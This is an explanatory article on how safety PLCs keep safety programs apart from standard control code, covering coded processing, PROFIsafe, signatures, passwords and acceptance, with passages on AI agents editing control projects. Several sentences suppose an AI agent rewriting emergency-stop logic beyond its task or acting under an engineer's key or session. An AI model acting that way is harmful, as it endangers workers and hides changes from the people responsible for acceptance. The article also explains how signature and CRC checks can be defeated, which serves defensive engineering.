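# Separation of safety programs from standard programs in safety PLCs, and AI-generated control code

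## What is a safety PLC, and why does it have two programs?

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is an industrial computer that controls a machine. It reads switches and sensors, runs a program, and turns motors, valves and lamps on or off. A safety PLC is a PLC that is certified for safety functions, such as stopping a robot when someone opens a gate, and can detect its own faults. Many safety PLCs run two programs: a standard program that makes the machine do its work, and a safety program that stops the machine when a person could get hurt. Anyone who writes, tests or changes the safety program must follow stricter rules.

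This design is older than AI code generation, but it now has a new use. Language models now write ordinary PLC code, and an AI agent (a language model that takes actions through tools) can edit and compile a project in the same engineering software that holds the safety program. Whether people can let AI work on one program without risking the other depends on what the manufacturers designed the separation to protect against.

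In a small robot cell, for example, a robot stands inside a fence and stacks boxes on pallets, and a conveyor carries the full pallets out through a gap in the fence. A light curtain (a row of light beams facing a receiver) guards the gap, and the robot stops when someone breaks the beams. Pallets break them too, so the controller mutes (ignores) the curtain for a few seconds while a pallet passes. Maintenance staff enter through a guard door, which has an emergency stop button next to it. After a stop, someone must press a reset button outside the fence before the cell can run again.

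### One scan, and the languages

In its simplest form a PLC repeats three steps for as long as it has power:

1. It copies the state of every input into memory.
2. It runs the program from beginning to end, using that copy.
3. It writes the results to the outputs.

Each pass is called a scan and usually takes milliseconds. If a pallet reaches a sensor halfway through step 2, the program does not react until the next scan. A signal can wait almost one full scan before the program reads it, and the output changes only at the end of the following scan. A robot keeps moving in the meantime, so designers of safety functions have to specify a response time.

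The International Electrotechnical Commission defines the usual PLC languages in its standard IEC 61131-3. In the current edition IEC (2025) specifies one textual language, Structured Text, and two graphical ones, Ladder Diagram and Function Block Diagram, along with a chart notation for arranging steps in sequence. The previous edition, from IEC (2013), still had a second textual language, Instruction List. Here are three lines of Structured Text for the conveyor in the robot cell:

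```
ConveyorRun := (StartButton OR ConveyorRun)
               AND NOT ExitBlocked
               AND SafetyOK;
```

The same logic in Ladder Diagram looks like a wiring drawing:

```
|  StartButton      ExitBlocked     SafetyOK     ConveyorRun |
|------[ ]------+-------[/]-----------[ ]------------( )-----|
|               |                                            |
|  ConveyorRun  |                                            |
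|------[ ]------+                                            |
```

The ladder reads from left to right, like a circuit that needs an unbroken path for current. Contacts in a row mean AND, parallel branches mean OR, and the slash means NOT. The lower branch keeps the belt running after the operator releases the start button. If `SafetyOK` becomes false, the belt stops, and it stays stopped when `SafetyOK` becomes true again because by then neither branch on the left is true.

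`SafetyOK` comes from the safety program. The safe value for signals of this kind is FALSE. According to CODESYS's *General Rules for Safety-Related Function Blocks*, TRUE means that the safety side is working properly and normal operation may go ahead. With this convention, a cut wire or a dead power supply reads as FALSE, and the machine stops. The line of code above is still ordinary control code. The safety program protects people by using its own outputs to cut power to the drives, whatever the value of `ConveyorRun`.

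Programmers have fewer options when writing safety programs than when writing standard ones. In the system that Siemens' *PROFIsafe and PROFINET with ET 200SP and SIMATIC S7-1500* (2021) teaches, they write fail-safe blocks only in ladder or function block diagrams, with fewer operations and data types than in standard code. The *Safety Software Technical Specification* (2023) from PLCopen, an industry association for PLC programming, also restricts the languages, data types and functions for safety work.

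### Safety functions and how reliable they must be

A safety function reduces the risk from one particular hazard to an acceptable level. This definition comes from *IFA Report 2/2017e*, a handbook by the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV) on the 2015 edition of the machinery standard ISO 13849-1. In practice, the function brings the machine to a safe state or keeps it there. It always works through a chain of a sensor that detects something, logic that processes the signal, and an actuator that switches. For the guard door, these are the door switch, the safety program, and the contactors (heavy-duty relays) that cut power to the robot.

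Two scales grade how reliably such a chain must work. IEC 61508, the basic standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, and IEC 62061, the machinery standard based on it, use the safety integrity level (SIL). ISO 13849-1 uses the performance level (PL), which runs from a to e. Machine builders mostly use PL. DGUV reports that 90% of the 715 respondents to a survey in 2012 and 2013 used ISO 13849-1.

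Each level corresponds to a range of failure probabilities. For a function needed no more than once a year, such as a shutdown in a chemical plant, this is the average probability that it fails when needed. For a function needed more often, it is the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour (PFHD).

| SIL | PL | Dangerous failures per hour (PFHD) | Failure on demand (SIL only) |
|---|---|---|---|
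| none | a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none |
| 1 | b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| 1 | c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| 2 | d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| 3 | e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| 4 | none | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

At 10⁻⁷ per hour, a function running continuously would fail dangerously about once in 1,100 years on average. SIL 4 is not used in machinery. Machines also rarely need the on-demand column, although Phoenix Contact, a maker of industrial components, lists the treatment of low-demand applications as one of the main changes in the revised IEC 62061.

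The designer finds the required level by asking whether the injury would be serious and irreversible, whether people are exposed often or for long, and whether they could get out of the way. In the guard door example, a blow from the robot can kill. Exposure counts as seldom because staff go in less often than every 15 minutes and for less than a twentieth of the operating time. The robot arm moves too fast for a person to avoid. On the decision tree in ISO 13849-1, those answers lead to PL d. With frequent entry, the result would be PL e.

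How the designer defines the safety function also changes the result, because the failure probabilities of all parts in the chain add up. DGUV describes a guard door with five drives behind it, only two of which can hurt a person standing there. Suppose the door switch and the logic together contribute 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, and each drive another 3 × 10⁻⁸ (illustrative figures). A safety function that stops all five drives totals 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, in the band for PL d. If it covers only the two dangerous drives, the total is 9 × 10⁻⁸, in the band for PL e. The hardware is the same in both cases, and ordinary control can still stop the other three drives.

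### Faults that no failure rate covers

The probabilities in the table describe random hardware failures, such as a contact welding shut or a transistor burning out. Good components, a second channel and automatic tests keep the risk from these failures low. The Siemens training example uses all three on a small sorting station. The emergency stop and the door switch each have two channels, so if one fails, the other still works. Feedback signals from two contactors in the load circuit show whether they have opened.

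Systematic faults come from mistakes in the specification, the design, the programming or a later modification, and they remain until someone changes the design. All software faults are systematic, since code does not wear out. Doubling the hardware does not help if both channels run the same wrong logic. If a programmer links the guard door to the wrong robot in the safety program, even a controller rated PL e will execute that mistake.

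Certifying the controller does not remove this problem. DGUV warns that even with certified software modules, wrong parameters and wrong logic can cause dangerous systematic failures, so someone must validate each new combination of modules. In a foreword to Siemens' *The Safety System for Industry*, a manual from about 2004, Alfred Beer of the inspection body TÜV SÜD wrote that end users who carefully follow the engineering guidelines "no longer have to give any thought to the functional safety", but that can be true of the controller itself at most.

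DGUV quotes figures of about 25 errors per 1,000 lines in normal software and two or three in well-written software. These figures are rough and do not come from ladder logic, so they are not a sound basis for predicting the errors in a given PLC program. They do make it plausible that a shorter safety program contains fewer errors, and a shorter program is easier to read and test in full.

### From relays to one controller

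A small American firm built the first PLC in 1969 to replace relay panels at General Motors, because reprogramming was quicker than rewiring a panel for every model change. Ladder Diagram looks like relay wiring because electricians of the time could already read it.

Safety circuits stayed with hard-wired relays for longer, because an ordinary PLC can fail with an output stuck on and may not detect the fault. Engineers wired emergency stops and door switches through dedicated safety relays, and later through separate safety controllers. Around 2004, the Siemens manual still described standard and safety technology as strictly separate, usually with different tools and methods for each. It listed the cost of training people twice and of linking the two sides as drawbacks. Siemens had a product to sell, but PLCopen also criticized the separation, on safety grounds. It said the safety part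 is often added at the end of a project and gets only limited testing when different systems, tools and people handle it.

The solution was a controller that runs both the standard program and the safety program. In the same manual, TÜV SÜD reported certifying such a Siemens system against IEC 61508 and named the combination of safety-related and other components as an advantage. A later standard, IEC's *Programmable controllers* (2012), sets the requirements for a "functional safety" PLC. In the current Siemens version, the two programs share one processor and one engineering tool, and the system can reach SIL 3 and PL e. This sharing is possible because the controller protects the safety data from interference by the standard program while both run. ZVEI, the German electrical industry association, sees configurable and programmable safety systems becoming more common and more complex.

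So the separation that once meant two cabinets and two sets of tools is now largely done in software. There are also other ways to build a safe machine. DGUV shows circuits in which ordinary PLCs take part in safety functions, up to about PL d, as long as the design adds enough independent checking around them.

### Why engineers keep the split

One controller can run everything, but the main reason not to write a single program is the work that follows a change to safety code. Under DGUV's rule, developers go back to the stage where they made the change and repeat everything after it. If only the code changes, they repeat the module test, the integration test and the validation of the safety functions. If the specification changes too, someone has to review it again.

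Such a rule would be impractical for standard code, which is usually much larger than the safety program and changes all the time, for example to handle a new box size, speed up a conveyor or add a message to the operator's screen. Separating the two programs lets people make these changes without a renewed acceptance (the documented review and test of the safety program), provided that the change does not affect a safety function. Signatures and passwords help to show that nobody has changed the safety program.

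Mixing safety and standard code would also subject the standard code to the strictest safety requirements. When the same software performs several safety functions with different performance levels, DGUV sees little chance of treating the functions differently during development and applies the requirements for the highest level to all of the software. By the same reasoning, a routine that counts boxes would have to meet those requirements if it were mixed into the guard door logic.

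A small safety program that rarely changes is partly an ideal. DGUV says safety software undergoes "fervent extension and adaptation work" while a machine is being commissioned, sometimes until the original specification no longer fits. Later, someone may want another guard door or emergency stop. But because the programs are split, only changes to the safety program need the full procedure.

### Which function goes where

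For the robot cell the division looks like this:

| Safety program | Standard program |
|---|---|
| Stop the robot and conveyor on emergency stop | Start and stop the conveyor for production |
| Stop the robot when the guard door opens, and prevent a restart while it is open | Run the robot's picking and stacking sequence |
| Stop the robot when something breaks the light curtain outside a valid muting period | Move pallets up to and through the gap |
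| Decide when muting begins and ends | Count boxes and pallets, select the pallet pattern |
| Process the reset button | Show messages and operate ordinary indicator lamps |

Most rows are obvious, but muting and reset are less so. Muting is a safety function, even though its purpose is to keep pallets moving, because it switches off a safeguard. A person who walks in during that time has no protection from the light curtain. DGUV lists muting as a safety function in its own right, and PLCopen provides ready-made blocks for it. The standard program may move the pallet, while the safety program uses its own sensors to check that whatever is passing behaves like a pallet.

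Resetting is also a safety function, because the person who presses the reset button confirms that nobody is left inside the fence. The reset should only lift the stop, not start the robot. `SafetyOK` then becomes true, and the standard program waits for an ordinary start command.

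## How does a controller keep the two programs apart while they run?

Manufacturers either give the safety program its own processor or run both programs on one processor and check the safety program's results before they reach the machine. Both methods are meant to provide freedom from interference, which means that a mistake in the standard program must not keep the safety program from stopping the machine.

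In the robot cell, the standard program could interfere with the safety program by overwriting the memory location that holds the state of the guard door, by using so much processor time that the safety program runs late, or by sending network traffic that delays the door signal. The processor can also make an error even when both programs are correct, for example because electrical noise from a drive flips a bit in memory.

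### A separate safety controller

Phoenix Contact's PLCnext range pairs a standard controller with a Safety PLC that has its own processor. According to *Safety-Related Application/Area*, a help page for the PLCnext Engineer software, each runs its own application with its own global variables and runtime configuration. If a programming mistake makes the pallet counter in the standard program write past the end of its list, it may corrupt other standard data and spoil the stacking pattern, but the state of the guard door is stored in the Safety PLC's memory.

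According to the PLCnext Engineer help page *Safety-Related Area*, the Safety PLC allows exactly one task, which runs exactly one program, `S_Main`. Programmers write the code in `S_Main`, but they cannot remove the program from the task or add a second one, and they can change only a few of the task's settings. So no other user task on the Safety PLC can delay the guard door logic.

The two controllers still have to exchange information, so programmers set up exchange variables, each linking a variable in the Safety PLC to one in the standard controller. The controllers would share `SafetyOK` this way. In the Safety PLC, an exchange variable has a standard data type, so nobody should mistake it for a safe signal.

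A separate processor protects the safety program from the standard program, but not from faults in the separate processor itself. If a bit flips inside the Safety PLC, the guard door logic can still produce a wrong result. A safety controller therefore needs to check its own calculations, whether or not the safety program shares its processor. A common method is to run the same logic on a second processor and compare the results.

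Rockwell Automation's GuardLogix controllers lie between the two designs. Standard and safety code share one project and one controller, but the safety code runs in a safety task, which starts at fixed intervals and has a time limit. The modular GuardLogix controllers need a second module, the safety partner, to reach SIL 3. It runs the safety task as an independent second channel, while the standard program runs only on the main controller.

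GuardLogix also divides variables, which it calls tags, into standard tags and safety tags. Standard code can read safety tags that are visible across the whole controller, but it cannot write to them. Safety code cannot use standard tags directly. To use a standard value there, the programmer has to map the standard tag to a safety tag, and the controller copies the value across. The mapping list shows every place where standard data enters the safety program.

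### One processor, two calculations

Siemens' fail-safe controllers run both programs on the same processor. According to Siemens' *Programming Guideline Safety for SIMATIC S7-1200/1500* (2023), all SIMATIC fail-safe controllers use a method called coded processing. When a programmer compiles the safety program, the compiler also generates a second, differently coded version, which Siemens calls the protection program. Programmers cannot edit the blocks that contain this second version, according to Siemens' *Programming Guideline for S7-1200/1500* (2018).

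One safety cycle has these steps:

1. The CPU reads the fail-safe inputs into memory.
2. It runs the safety program as the programmer wrote it.
3. It runs the coded version.
4. It compares the two results.
5. If they match as they should, it writes the fail-safe outputs. If they do not, it goes to stop and makes an entry in its diagnostics buffer.

The method replaces a second processor with a second calculation at a later time. In its 2004 manual Siemens called this "time redundancy and diversity" and illustrated it with two input signals, A and B. In the robot cell, A could mean that the guard door is closed and B that nobody has pressed the emergency stop. The robot may have power only when both are 1. The CPU calculates the answer once with AND, and once with inverted signals and OR:

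```
C = A AND B
D = (NOT A) OR (NOT B)
```

Logically, D must always be the opposite of C. Suppose the door is closed and someone presses the emergency stop, so A = 1 and B = 0. Then C is 0. NOT A is 0 and NOT B is 1, so D is 1. Because the results are opposite, the CPU accepts C and keeps the power off.

The table shows the same situation with different faults. In every row the correct decision is to keep the power off.

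| What happens | C | D | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 0 | 1 | Results are opposite, power stays off |
| B flips to 1 during the first calculation only | 1 | 1 | CPU stops |
| The processor returns 1 for every logic operation | 1 | 1 | CPU stops |
| B was already wrong when the CPU read it | 1 | 0 | Results are opposite, robot gets power |

The third row shows why the second calculation doesn't repeat the first. If a faulty processor always returned 1, running the same AND twice would give 1 both times, and the results would agree. Because the two calculations should give opposite results, a fault that pushes both results in the same direction shows up.

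Comparing the two calculations does not catch the fault in the last row, because both start from the same wrong input. Other parts of the system have to catch it. In the Siemens system, the fail-safe input and output modules have a redundant internal structure and test themselves for short circuits and broken wires. They also check whether two channels that should agree differ for too long. When the CPU detects such a fault, it takes the channel or the whole module out of use and uses the value 0 instead. For the emergency stop, 0 means "pressed", so the robot stops.

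### From the simple picture to the current controllers

The AND and OR example explains the principle well, but it is more than twenty years old, and the coding in current CPUs is probably more elaborate. In the 2023 guideline, Siemens confirms the order of the steps, the comparison and the stop, but it describes the second version only as diverse and encoded and does not publish the coding.

Siemens recommends avoiding jumps and using as few timers as possible in safety programs, because both make the coded version slower. In a standard program, a jump is a simple branch, and nothing checks whether the processor took it by mistake, for example after a memory error. In a safety program, the CPU has to check that it is in the right branch, so the coded version calculates both alternatives in full. Timers also take a lot of processing time, and even the ready-made emergency stop block contains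 one.

Besides the comparison, Siemens's training text lists regular self-tests, tests of the processor's commands, and monitoring of the order and timing in which the program runs. These checks matter because a comparison alone might miss a block that the processor skipped in both calculations.

All this can make a single processor reliable enough for the highest level used in machinery. For one fail-safe CPU of the 2004 generation, Siemens gave a probability of 5.42 × 10⁻¹⁰ dangerous failures per hour, counting only random hardware failures. That is about half a percent of the upper limit for PL e, which leaves nearly all of the limit for sensors, contactors and the rest of the chain. TÜV SÜD wrote in the same manual that proving the high rate of fault detection had been a challenge both for Siemens and for TÜV SÜD's own evaluation.

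One disadvantage of sharing a controller is that the two programs stop together. When the comparison fails, the whole CPU goes into stop mode, which also halts the conveyor logic and the pallet counter.

### Sharing time and memory

On a shared processor, the safety program must also run on time. The CPU starts it at fixed intervals and gives it a priority. In an example from the 2023 guideline, the standard program takes 30 milliseconds of processor time and has priority 11 or lower. The safety program takes 5 milliseconds and has priority 12, so it interrupts the standard program whenever it is due.

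| Safety program starts every | Share of time left for the standard program | Average time for one standard pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 50% | 60 ms |
| 20 ms | 75% | 40 ms |
| 30 ms | 83% | 36 ms |

(The last two columns are derived from Siemens' figures.) A short interval makes the robot stop sooner after someone opens the door, but it slows the conveyor logic. With these priorities, the safety program can delay the standard program, but not the other way round.

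Whether standard code can interrupt the safety program depends on how the engineer sets the priorities. Siemens' *Programmierleitfaden Safety für SIMATIC S7-1200/1500* (2024), a later German edition of the guideline, still warns that higher-priority blocks, such as those for motion control, can interrupt the safety program. To rule this out, the engineer has to adjust the priorities. If the safety program's interval is shorter than the time it needs to run, the CPU goes to stop. Badly arranged standard code can therefore delay the safety program, and the time monitoring has to trigger a stop if the delay is too long.

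Shared memory can cause a different problem even when every value is correct. Suppose the safety program reads a value that a person can change on the operator's screen. By default, communication with the screen has a higher priority than the safety program, so a new value can arrive between steps 2 and 3 of the safety cycle. The first calculation then uses the old value and the coded one uses the new value. If A is 1 and B changes from 1 to 0, C and D are both 1, and the CPU stops.

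Siemens says that what it calls data corruption most often happens because the standard program or an external device writes a value while the safety program is reading it. Copying the value into a buffer before the safety cycle starts ensures that both calculations use the same copy. Without the buffer, the machine remains safe but stops for no visible reason, which a production manager may find hard to accept and a maintenance engineer may have trouble diagnosing.

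### Sending safe signals over an ordinary network

The door switch, the controller and the contactors are often in different places. Earlier distributed safety systems connected them through a separate safety network. Siemens brought out its first fail-safe controller with PROFIsafe in 1999. This protocol sends safety messages over the same PROFIBUS or PROFINET cable as ordinary ones. The cables and network switches do not have to be safety-rated. Engineers call such a network a black channel. They assume anything can go wrong inside it, so they put all the checks at the two ends.

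Each safety message contains the signal values and a check value, which the sender calculates from the message. The receiver does the same calculation and compares the results. Both ends also keep a running message count, store the addresses for their connection, and have a time limit for the next valid message.

| Network fault | Example in the robot cell | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Old message arrives again | "Door closed" arrives after someone has opened the door | Sequence number |
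| Message is lost or late | "Door open" does not reach the controller | Time limit |
| Message goes to the wrong receiver | The signal comes from the door of the next cell | Addresses |
| Bits change on the way | "Open" turns into "closed" | Check value |

In current versions of PROFIsafe, the sender and the receiver each keep their own count, so the sequence number is not sent as a separate field. Both include the count and the addresses when calculating the check value. An old or misdirected message therefore produces the wrong check value, just as a damaged one does.

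The time limit also covers the simplest fault, in which no messages arrive. If someone cuts the network cable, the controller receives no valid message about the door and treats it as open when the time limit expires. Likewise, if the CPU goes into STOP mode or loses power, the output modules no longer receive valid messages, so they switch off their outputs and the contactors open. Someone must acknowledge a communication fault before the module goes back into use.

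Heavy standard traffic can therefore stop the machine, but it cannot hold back a door signal for longer than the time limit without a reaction. Engineers are tempted to choose a generous limit, because it means fewer needless stops. The price is distance. In its 2004 manual Siemens gives the formula for how far a light curtain must be from the danger:

S = K × T + C

S is the minimum distance, K the speed at which a person approaches, T the total delay until the machine stands still, and C an additional clearance. At a walking speed of 1.6 meters per second, another 100 milliseconds of delay adds 16 centimeters to the minimum distance, which may be more space than the builder has in a cramped factory.

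### Safe data types

The checks described so far take place while the machine runs, but safe data types help earlier, when people write and read the code. An ordinary Boolean variable doesn't show whether its value comes from a two-channel door switch or a button on a screen. PLCopen's safety specification adds a second Boolean type for safety-related signals. The engineering software can use this type to identify the safety-critical parts of a program, guide the programmer towards permitted connections and prevent incorrect ones.

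CODESYS uses type names that begin with `SAFE`, such as `SAFEBOOL`, and variables of these types have names that begin with `S_`. In the following two lines, `AutoMode` and `ServiceMode` are ordinary Boolean variables and the other two are safe ones:

```
S_RobotEnable := S_DoorClosed AND AutoMode;
S_RobotEnable := S_DoorClosed OR ServiceMode;
```

In the first line, a wrong value of `AutoMode` can keep the robot off, but it cannot switch it on while the door is open. In the second line, a wrong value of `ServiceMode` can override the door signal. A reviewer who sees a name without `S_` next to an OR therefore knows to check that line more closely.

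In PLCnext Engineer, programmers can mix safe and standard variables in a safety worksheet and connect them directly if they follow certain rules. The software then converts the type automatically. To keep the difference visible, it colors safe variables yellow and draws the main safe signal paths as thick yellow lines. Standard variables have no color.

A safe type shows where a value is supposed to come from, but it does not make the value correct. If an electrician connects the wrong door's switch to `S_DoorClosed`, the variable is still yellow. A programmer can also give a safe type to a variable that should not have one, so someone has to check the connections between the variables and the real inputs.

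### What "protected" means

Siemens describes the safety data in its training text as "protected from unwanted interference by data of the standard user program". The guideline allows a closer test of this claim.

The controller prevents some interference from the standard program, but often it only detects interference after it happens. For example, the standard instructions for creating and deleting data blocks do not work on fail-safe ones. However, Siemens lists standard code that changes fail-safe data, either directly or through a pointer that accidentally leads to the wrong address, among the mistakes that can stop the CPU. The standard program can thus make the forbidden write, and the CPU then stops because the comparison fails. Siemens also tells programmers to switch off the setting that makes fail-safe variables writable from operator screens and over OPC UA, a common protocol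 for exchanging industrial data, so part of the separation depends on people setting up the project correctly.

This is strong protection against accidents. A stray write would go unnoticed only if it changed both a value and its coded counterpart so that they still matched. The guideline gives no detection rate for such writes, so the evidence for this protection is the design and its certification, not a published experiment. Siemens concedes that the two programs cannot be completely separate, because each needs information from the other. If the standard program delivers a steady but wrong value through a permitted connection, both calculations use it and agree, so comparing them does not reveal the error.

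An attacker who understood the coding could try to change a value and its counterpart together, and Siemens does not claim that the comparison would catch this. The PROFIsafe check value detects random damage, but it is not a secret, so an attacker who knows the method, the addresses and the current count could calculate a valid one for a false message. The security notice in *SIMATIC Safety* (2022), Siemens' programming manual for these systems, makes customers responsible for preventing unauthorized access to their plants, machines and networks.

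Someone with no knowledge of the coding can defeat the comparison much more easily by editing the safety program in the engineering software. Suppose they change `A AND B` to `A OR B` and compile the program. The compiler generates a matching second version, `(NOT A) AND (NOT B)`. With the door closed and the emergency stop pressed, the first calculation gives 1 and the second gives 0. The results are opposite, as the check requires, so the robot gets power.

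An engineer who selects the wrong gate by accident gets the same result as a saboteur, and so does an AI agent that misunderstands a request. A separate Safety PLC would also run the changed program exactly as written. "Unwanted interference" therefore covers only what the standard program does to the safety program while both are running, not unwanted edits. The comparison can show only that the processor correctly ran the program it received, so protection against edits has to come from passwords, signatures and acceptance.

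## What do signatures, passwords and acceptance protect?

A change to the robot cell needs passwords, safety signatures and acceptance. Passwords limit who can edit the safety program and load it into the controller. Safety signatures make changes visible. During acceptance, people check whether the program does what its specification requires.

### One change, from login to restart

Suppose the factory switches to longer pallets. They take six seconds to pass through the gap in the fence, but the safety program ends muting after four, so every pallet stops the robot. An engineer wants to raise the limit to six seconds. In a Siemens system she would take roughly these steps, based on the programming manual from Siemens:

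1. She opens the project in the engineering software and logs in with the password for the safety program.
2. She changes the time limit in the muting logic.
3. She compiles the safety program, and the engineering software calculates a new signature.
4. She stops the CPU and loads the new program, using a second password that belongs to the CPU.
5. She restarts the CPU and checks that its signature matches the one in her project.
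6. She compares the project with the last accepted version, works out what the change could affect, and tests those functions.
7. She prints the documentation, and the person responsible for acceptance checks it and signs the record.
8. The operators reset the safety program and start production again.

She has to stop the CPU in step 4 because in normal safety mode nobody can change the safety program while it is running.

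Step 5 matters because one computer can often reach several CPUs over the network, and the new program may have gone to the CPU of a neighboring robot cell. Siemens therefore requires a different password for each CPU in such a network. The engineer can also identify the connected CPU by making its LED flash. Many CPUs show the signature on their display or web page, so a maintenance technician can check it without the engineering software.

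In step 6, the engineer checks what has changed since the last acceptance by comparing two projects on her computer, the archived one that passed that acceptance and the new one. Comparing the CPU with the project would only show whether the right program is in the CPU. Among the blocks that people wrote, only the muting block should differ. If the emergency stop block differs too, someone has changed it, perhaps by accident. Siemens requires a check for such unintended changes. It would also reveal if an AI agent that was supposed to change the muting time had rewritten part of the emergency stop logic as well.

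The change means the light curtain can stay muted for up to two seconds longer, and a person walking at 1.6 meters per second covers 3.2 meters in that time. The engineer therefore has to retest whether the muting sensors can tell a pallet from someone walking in behind it, even though she has not changed that part of the program. Siemens calls this step an impact analysis. It also notes that function tests can verify times only to a limited extent, so she should check the six-second value in the printed documentation too.

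### What the signature covers

The engineering software calculates several signatures from different parts of the project:

| Siemens signature | Changes when someone changes |
|---|---|
| Software signature | The safety program |
| Hardware signature | The safety-related hardware configuration |
| Communication address signature | The name or identifier of certain safety connections, for example between controllers |
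| Collective signature | Any of the safety-related project data |

The new muting time changes the software signature but not the hardware signature. If the engineer gives the door switch's input module a new PROFIsafe address, the hardware signature changes because she enters the address in the hardware configuration. The software signature stays the same because the safety logic has not changed. The collective signature changes in both cases.

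A new address still needs acceptance, because PROFIsafe can recognize misdirected messages only if no two devices have the same address. In the configurations that Siemens supports, the engineering software checks this for all modules that belong to one CPU, but people have to check it for the rest of the network. Each module has a parameter signature that leaves out the addresses. If this signature is unchanged, only the address is different, and the reviewer just has to check that no other device uses the new address.

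Each fail-safe block and each group of blocks also has a signature. A reviewer can compare the signatures in two printouts to find the changed block without reading all the code. PLCnext Engineer also shows checksums for the whole project and for individual parts of the safety code. Users compare them by hand with the printed documentation of the archived version.

The signature does not cover the standard program, so an unchanged signature does not prove that the safety program receives the same data as before. On newer Siemens CPUs, programmers can run standard functions directly before and after the safety program, for example to copy data. They can change the contents of these functions while the CPU is running without changing the collective signature. Siemens also warns in its guideline that the signature may not reveal a wrong connection when the safety program gets the value of an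 ordinary input through the standard program.

### How likely is an accidental match?

A signature is much shorter than the program, so two different programs can have the same one. An n-bit signature has 2ⁿ possible values. If a change to the program produces a random signature, the probability that it matches the old one is 2⁻ⁿ.

| Length of check value | Probability of an accidental match |
|---|---|
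| 16 bits | 1 in 65,536 |
| 32 bits | 1 in 4.3 billion, or 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 64 bits | 1 in 18 billion billion, or 5.4 × 10⁻²⁰ |

Siemens CPUs store the collective signature in a 32-bit variable. If a factory changed its safety program 1,000 times, the probability that any of the new versions had the same signature as a particular accepted version would be about 1 in 4.3 million.

The probability that any two of 1,000 versions share a signature is higher, about 1 in 8,600, because there are 499,500 possible pairs. This would matter only if someone picked a version from the archive by its signature without checking the date or name.

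Siemens and PLCnext Engineer both use the term CRC (cyclic redundancy check) for their check values. A CRC treats the data as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed value using arithmetic without carries or borrows, and keeps the remainder. If a change affects only a stretch of data no longer than the CRC, the remainder always changes. For changes spread over a longer stretch, 2⁻ⁿ is a reasonable estimate of the probability that an n-bit CRC stays the same.

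An accidental match is therefore not a serious concern in practice. In its guideline, Siemens recommends the signature as a reliable way to detect changes, but in the manual it describes the signature as a quick check and adds that only a full comparison reliably shows whether two safety programs are identical. For example, the CPU and the project can have the same collective signature but contain different versions of the fail-safe blocks, in which case the engineer has to load the program again. Siemens gives the manual precedence over the guideline, so engineers should follow the stricter rule and rely on the full comparison.

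### A signature without a signer

The word "signature" is a little misleading, because this check value, like the one in PROFIsafe, is calculated without a secret. Two engineers who compile the same safety program with the same settings should get the same value. Someone who changes and compiles the program without permission also gets a valid value. It differs from the one in the acceptance record, but someone has to compare the two to notice.

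A CRC is also not designed to withstand someone who deliberately looks for a different program with the same value, but a cryptographic signature is. The signer's software first calculates a much longer check value, often 256 bits, using a method that makes it practically impossible to find a second program with the same value. It then signs this value with a private key that only the signer should have. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature, but cannot produce a valid one for another program. A controller could use this check to reject every program that an authorized person has not signed.

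Even then, the signature identifies a key, not a person. If an AI agent could use the engineer's private key, its changes would carry her signature. A cryptographic signature can also be valid on a program with a mistake in the guard door logic.

### Who made the change?

People need a log to find out who changed the safety program. Siemens' change history provides one if an engineer switches it on, which Siemens recommends doing before production begins. It records the user name, the time of compiling, the collective signature, the compiled blocks with their signatures, and each time someone loads the program. The log depends on the CPU's name, so the software starts a new one if someone renames the CPU. It also starts a new one after 5,000 entries.

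PLCnext Engineer writes a safety log that users cannot delete. It records, for example, when someone inserts or removes a safety-related device, changes its parameters, or confirms the connection between a variable and a real input. A checksum over the log helps detect damage to the file. Each entry lists the date, the time, an event code and the type of change, but no user name, so the log is more useful for finding out what happened and when than who did it.

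The user name in a log may not identify who made a change. If four technicians share one account, the log shows the same name for all of them. If an AI agent works in an engineer's open session, the log will probably show the engineer's name, and nobody can tell later which changes she made herself.

Siemens does not allow reviewers to use the change history to find changes during acceptance, and it repeats this ban in the 2024 German edition of the guideline. Reviewers have to compare the two projects instead. The change history can help explain a difference after they have found it.

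### Passwords for editing and loading

With Siemens, the safety program password is needed for work on the project, such as editing fail-safe blocks, changing safety-related module settings and compiling. The CPU password is needed for work on the controller, such as loading or deleting fail-safe blocks. Someone who knows only the safety program password can prepare a change but cannot load it into the controller, while someone with only the CPU password could still load an existing version, including an old one with a known mistake.

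Newer CPUs also have access levels. "Full access (no protection)" lets users change only the standard program. To change fail-safe blocks, they need "Full access incl. fail-safe", which has its own password. The programmer who adjusts the conveyor can therefore load new code without being able to replace the guard door logic. On the older S7-300 and S7-400 controllers, the CPU password could give access to both programs. Siemens therefore requires special write protection for fail-safe blocks if people change the standard program during production.

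A company can also replace the safety program's password with individual user rights, which an administrator grants to the users who may edit safety-related data. This is usually better than a shared password, because the administrator can remove one person's right without giving everyone else a new password.

PLCnext Engineer's *Safety PLC Password Protection* describes a similar pair of passwords. The project password lets users edit the safety-related parts of the project. The controller password lets them write to the Safety PLC, change its operating mode and use debugging commands. People can still read the safety data without either password, so an engineer or an AI tool can read the guard door logic to understand the machine but can't change that logic.

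In Rockwell's GuardLogix controllers, the engineer generates a safety signature when the safety program is ready. After that, no one can edit the safety code without first deleting the signature. The safety lock also prevents edits, and engineers can set passwords for locking and unlocking.

The Rockwell method makes it more obvious that someone has started to change the program, because a missing signature is easy to see. In a Siemens or PLCnext project, the new value looks much like the old one until someone compares them. The Rockwell method loses this advantage once the engineer finishes the change and generates a new signature, which someone still has to compare with the acceptance record.

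### Mode switches and disabled safety mode

Some controllers also have a physical switch, such as the key switch on many GuardLogix controllers, which has positions for running, remote operation and programming. Software cannot turn the key, and while the key is in the run position, the engineering software cannot load a new program, whatever passwords the user has.

The key switch only helps if people turn it back. Leaving the key in the programming or remote position is convenient during commissioning, and production runs just as well that way. In the 2017 Triton attack, intruders tampered with safety controllers at a petrochemical plant where the key had been left in the programming position.

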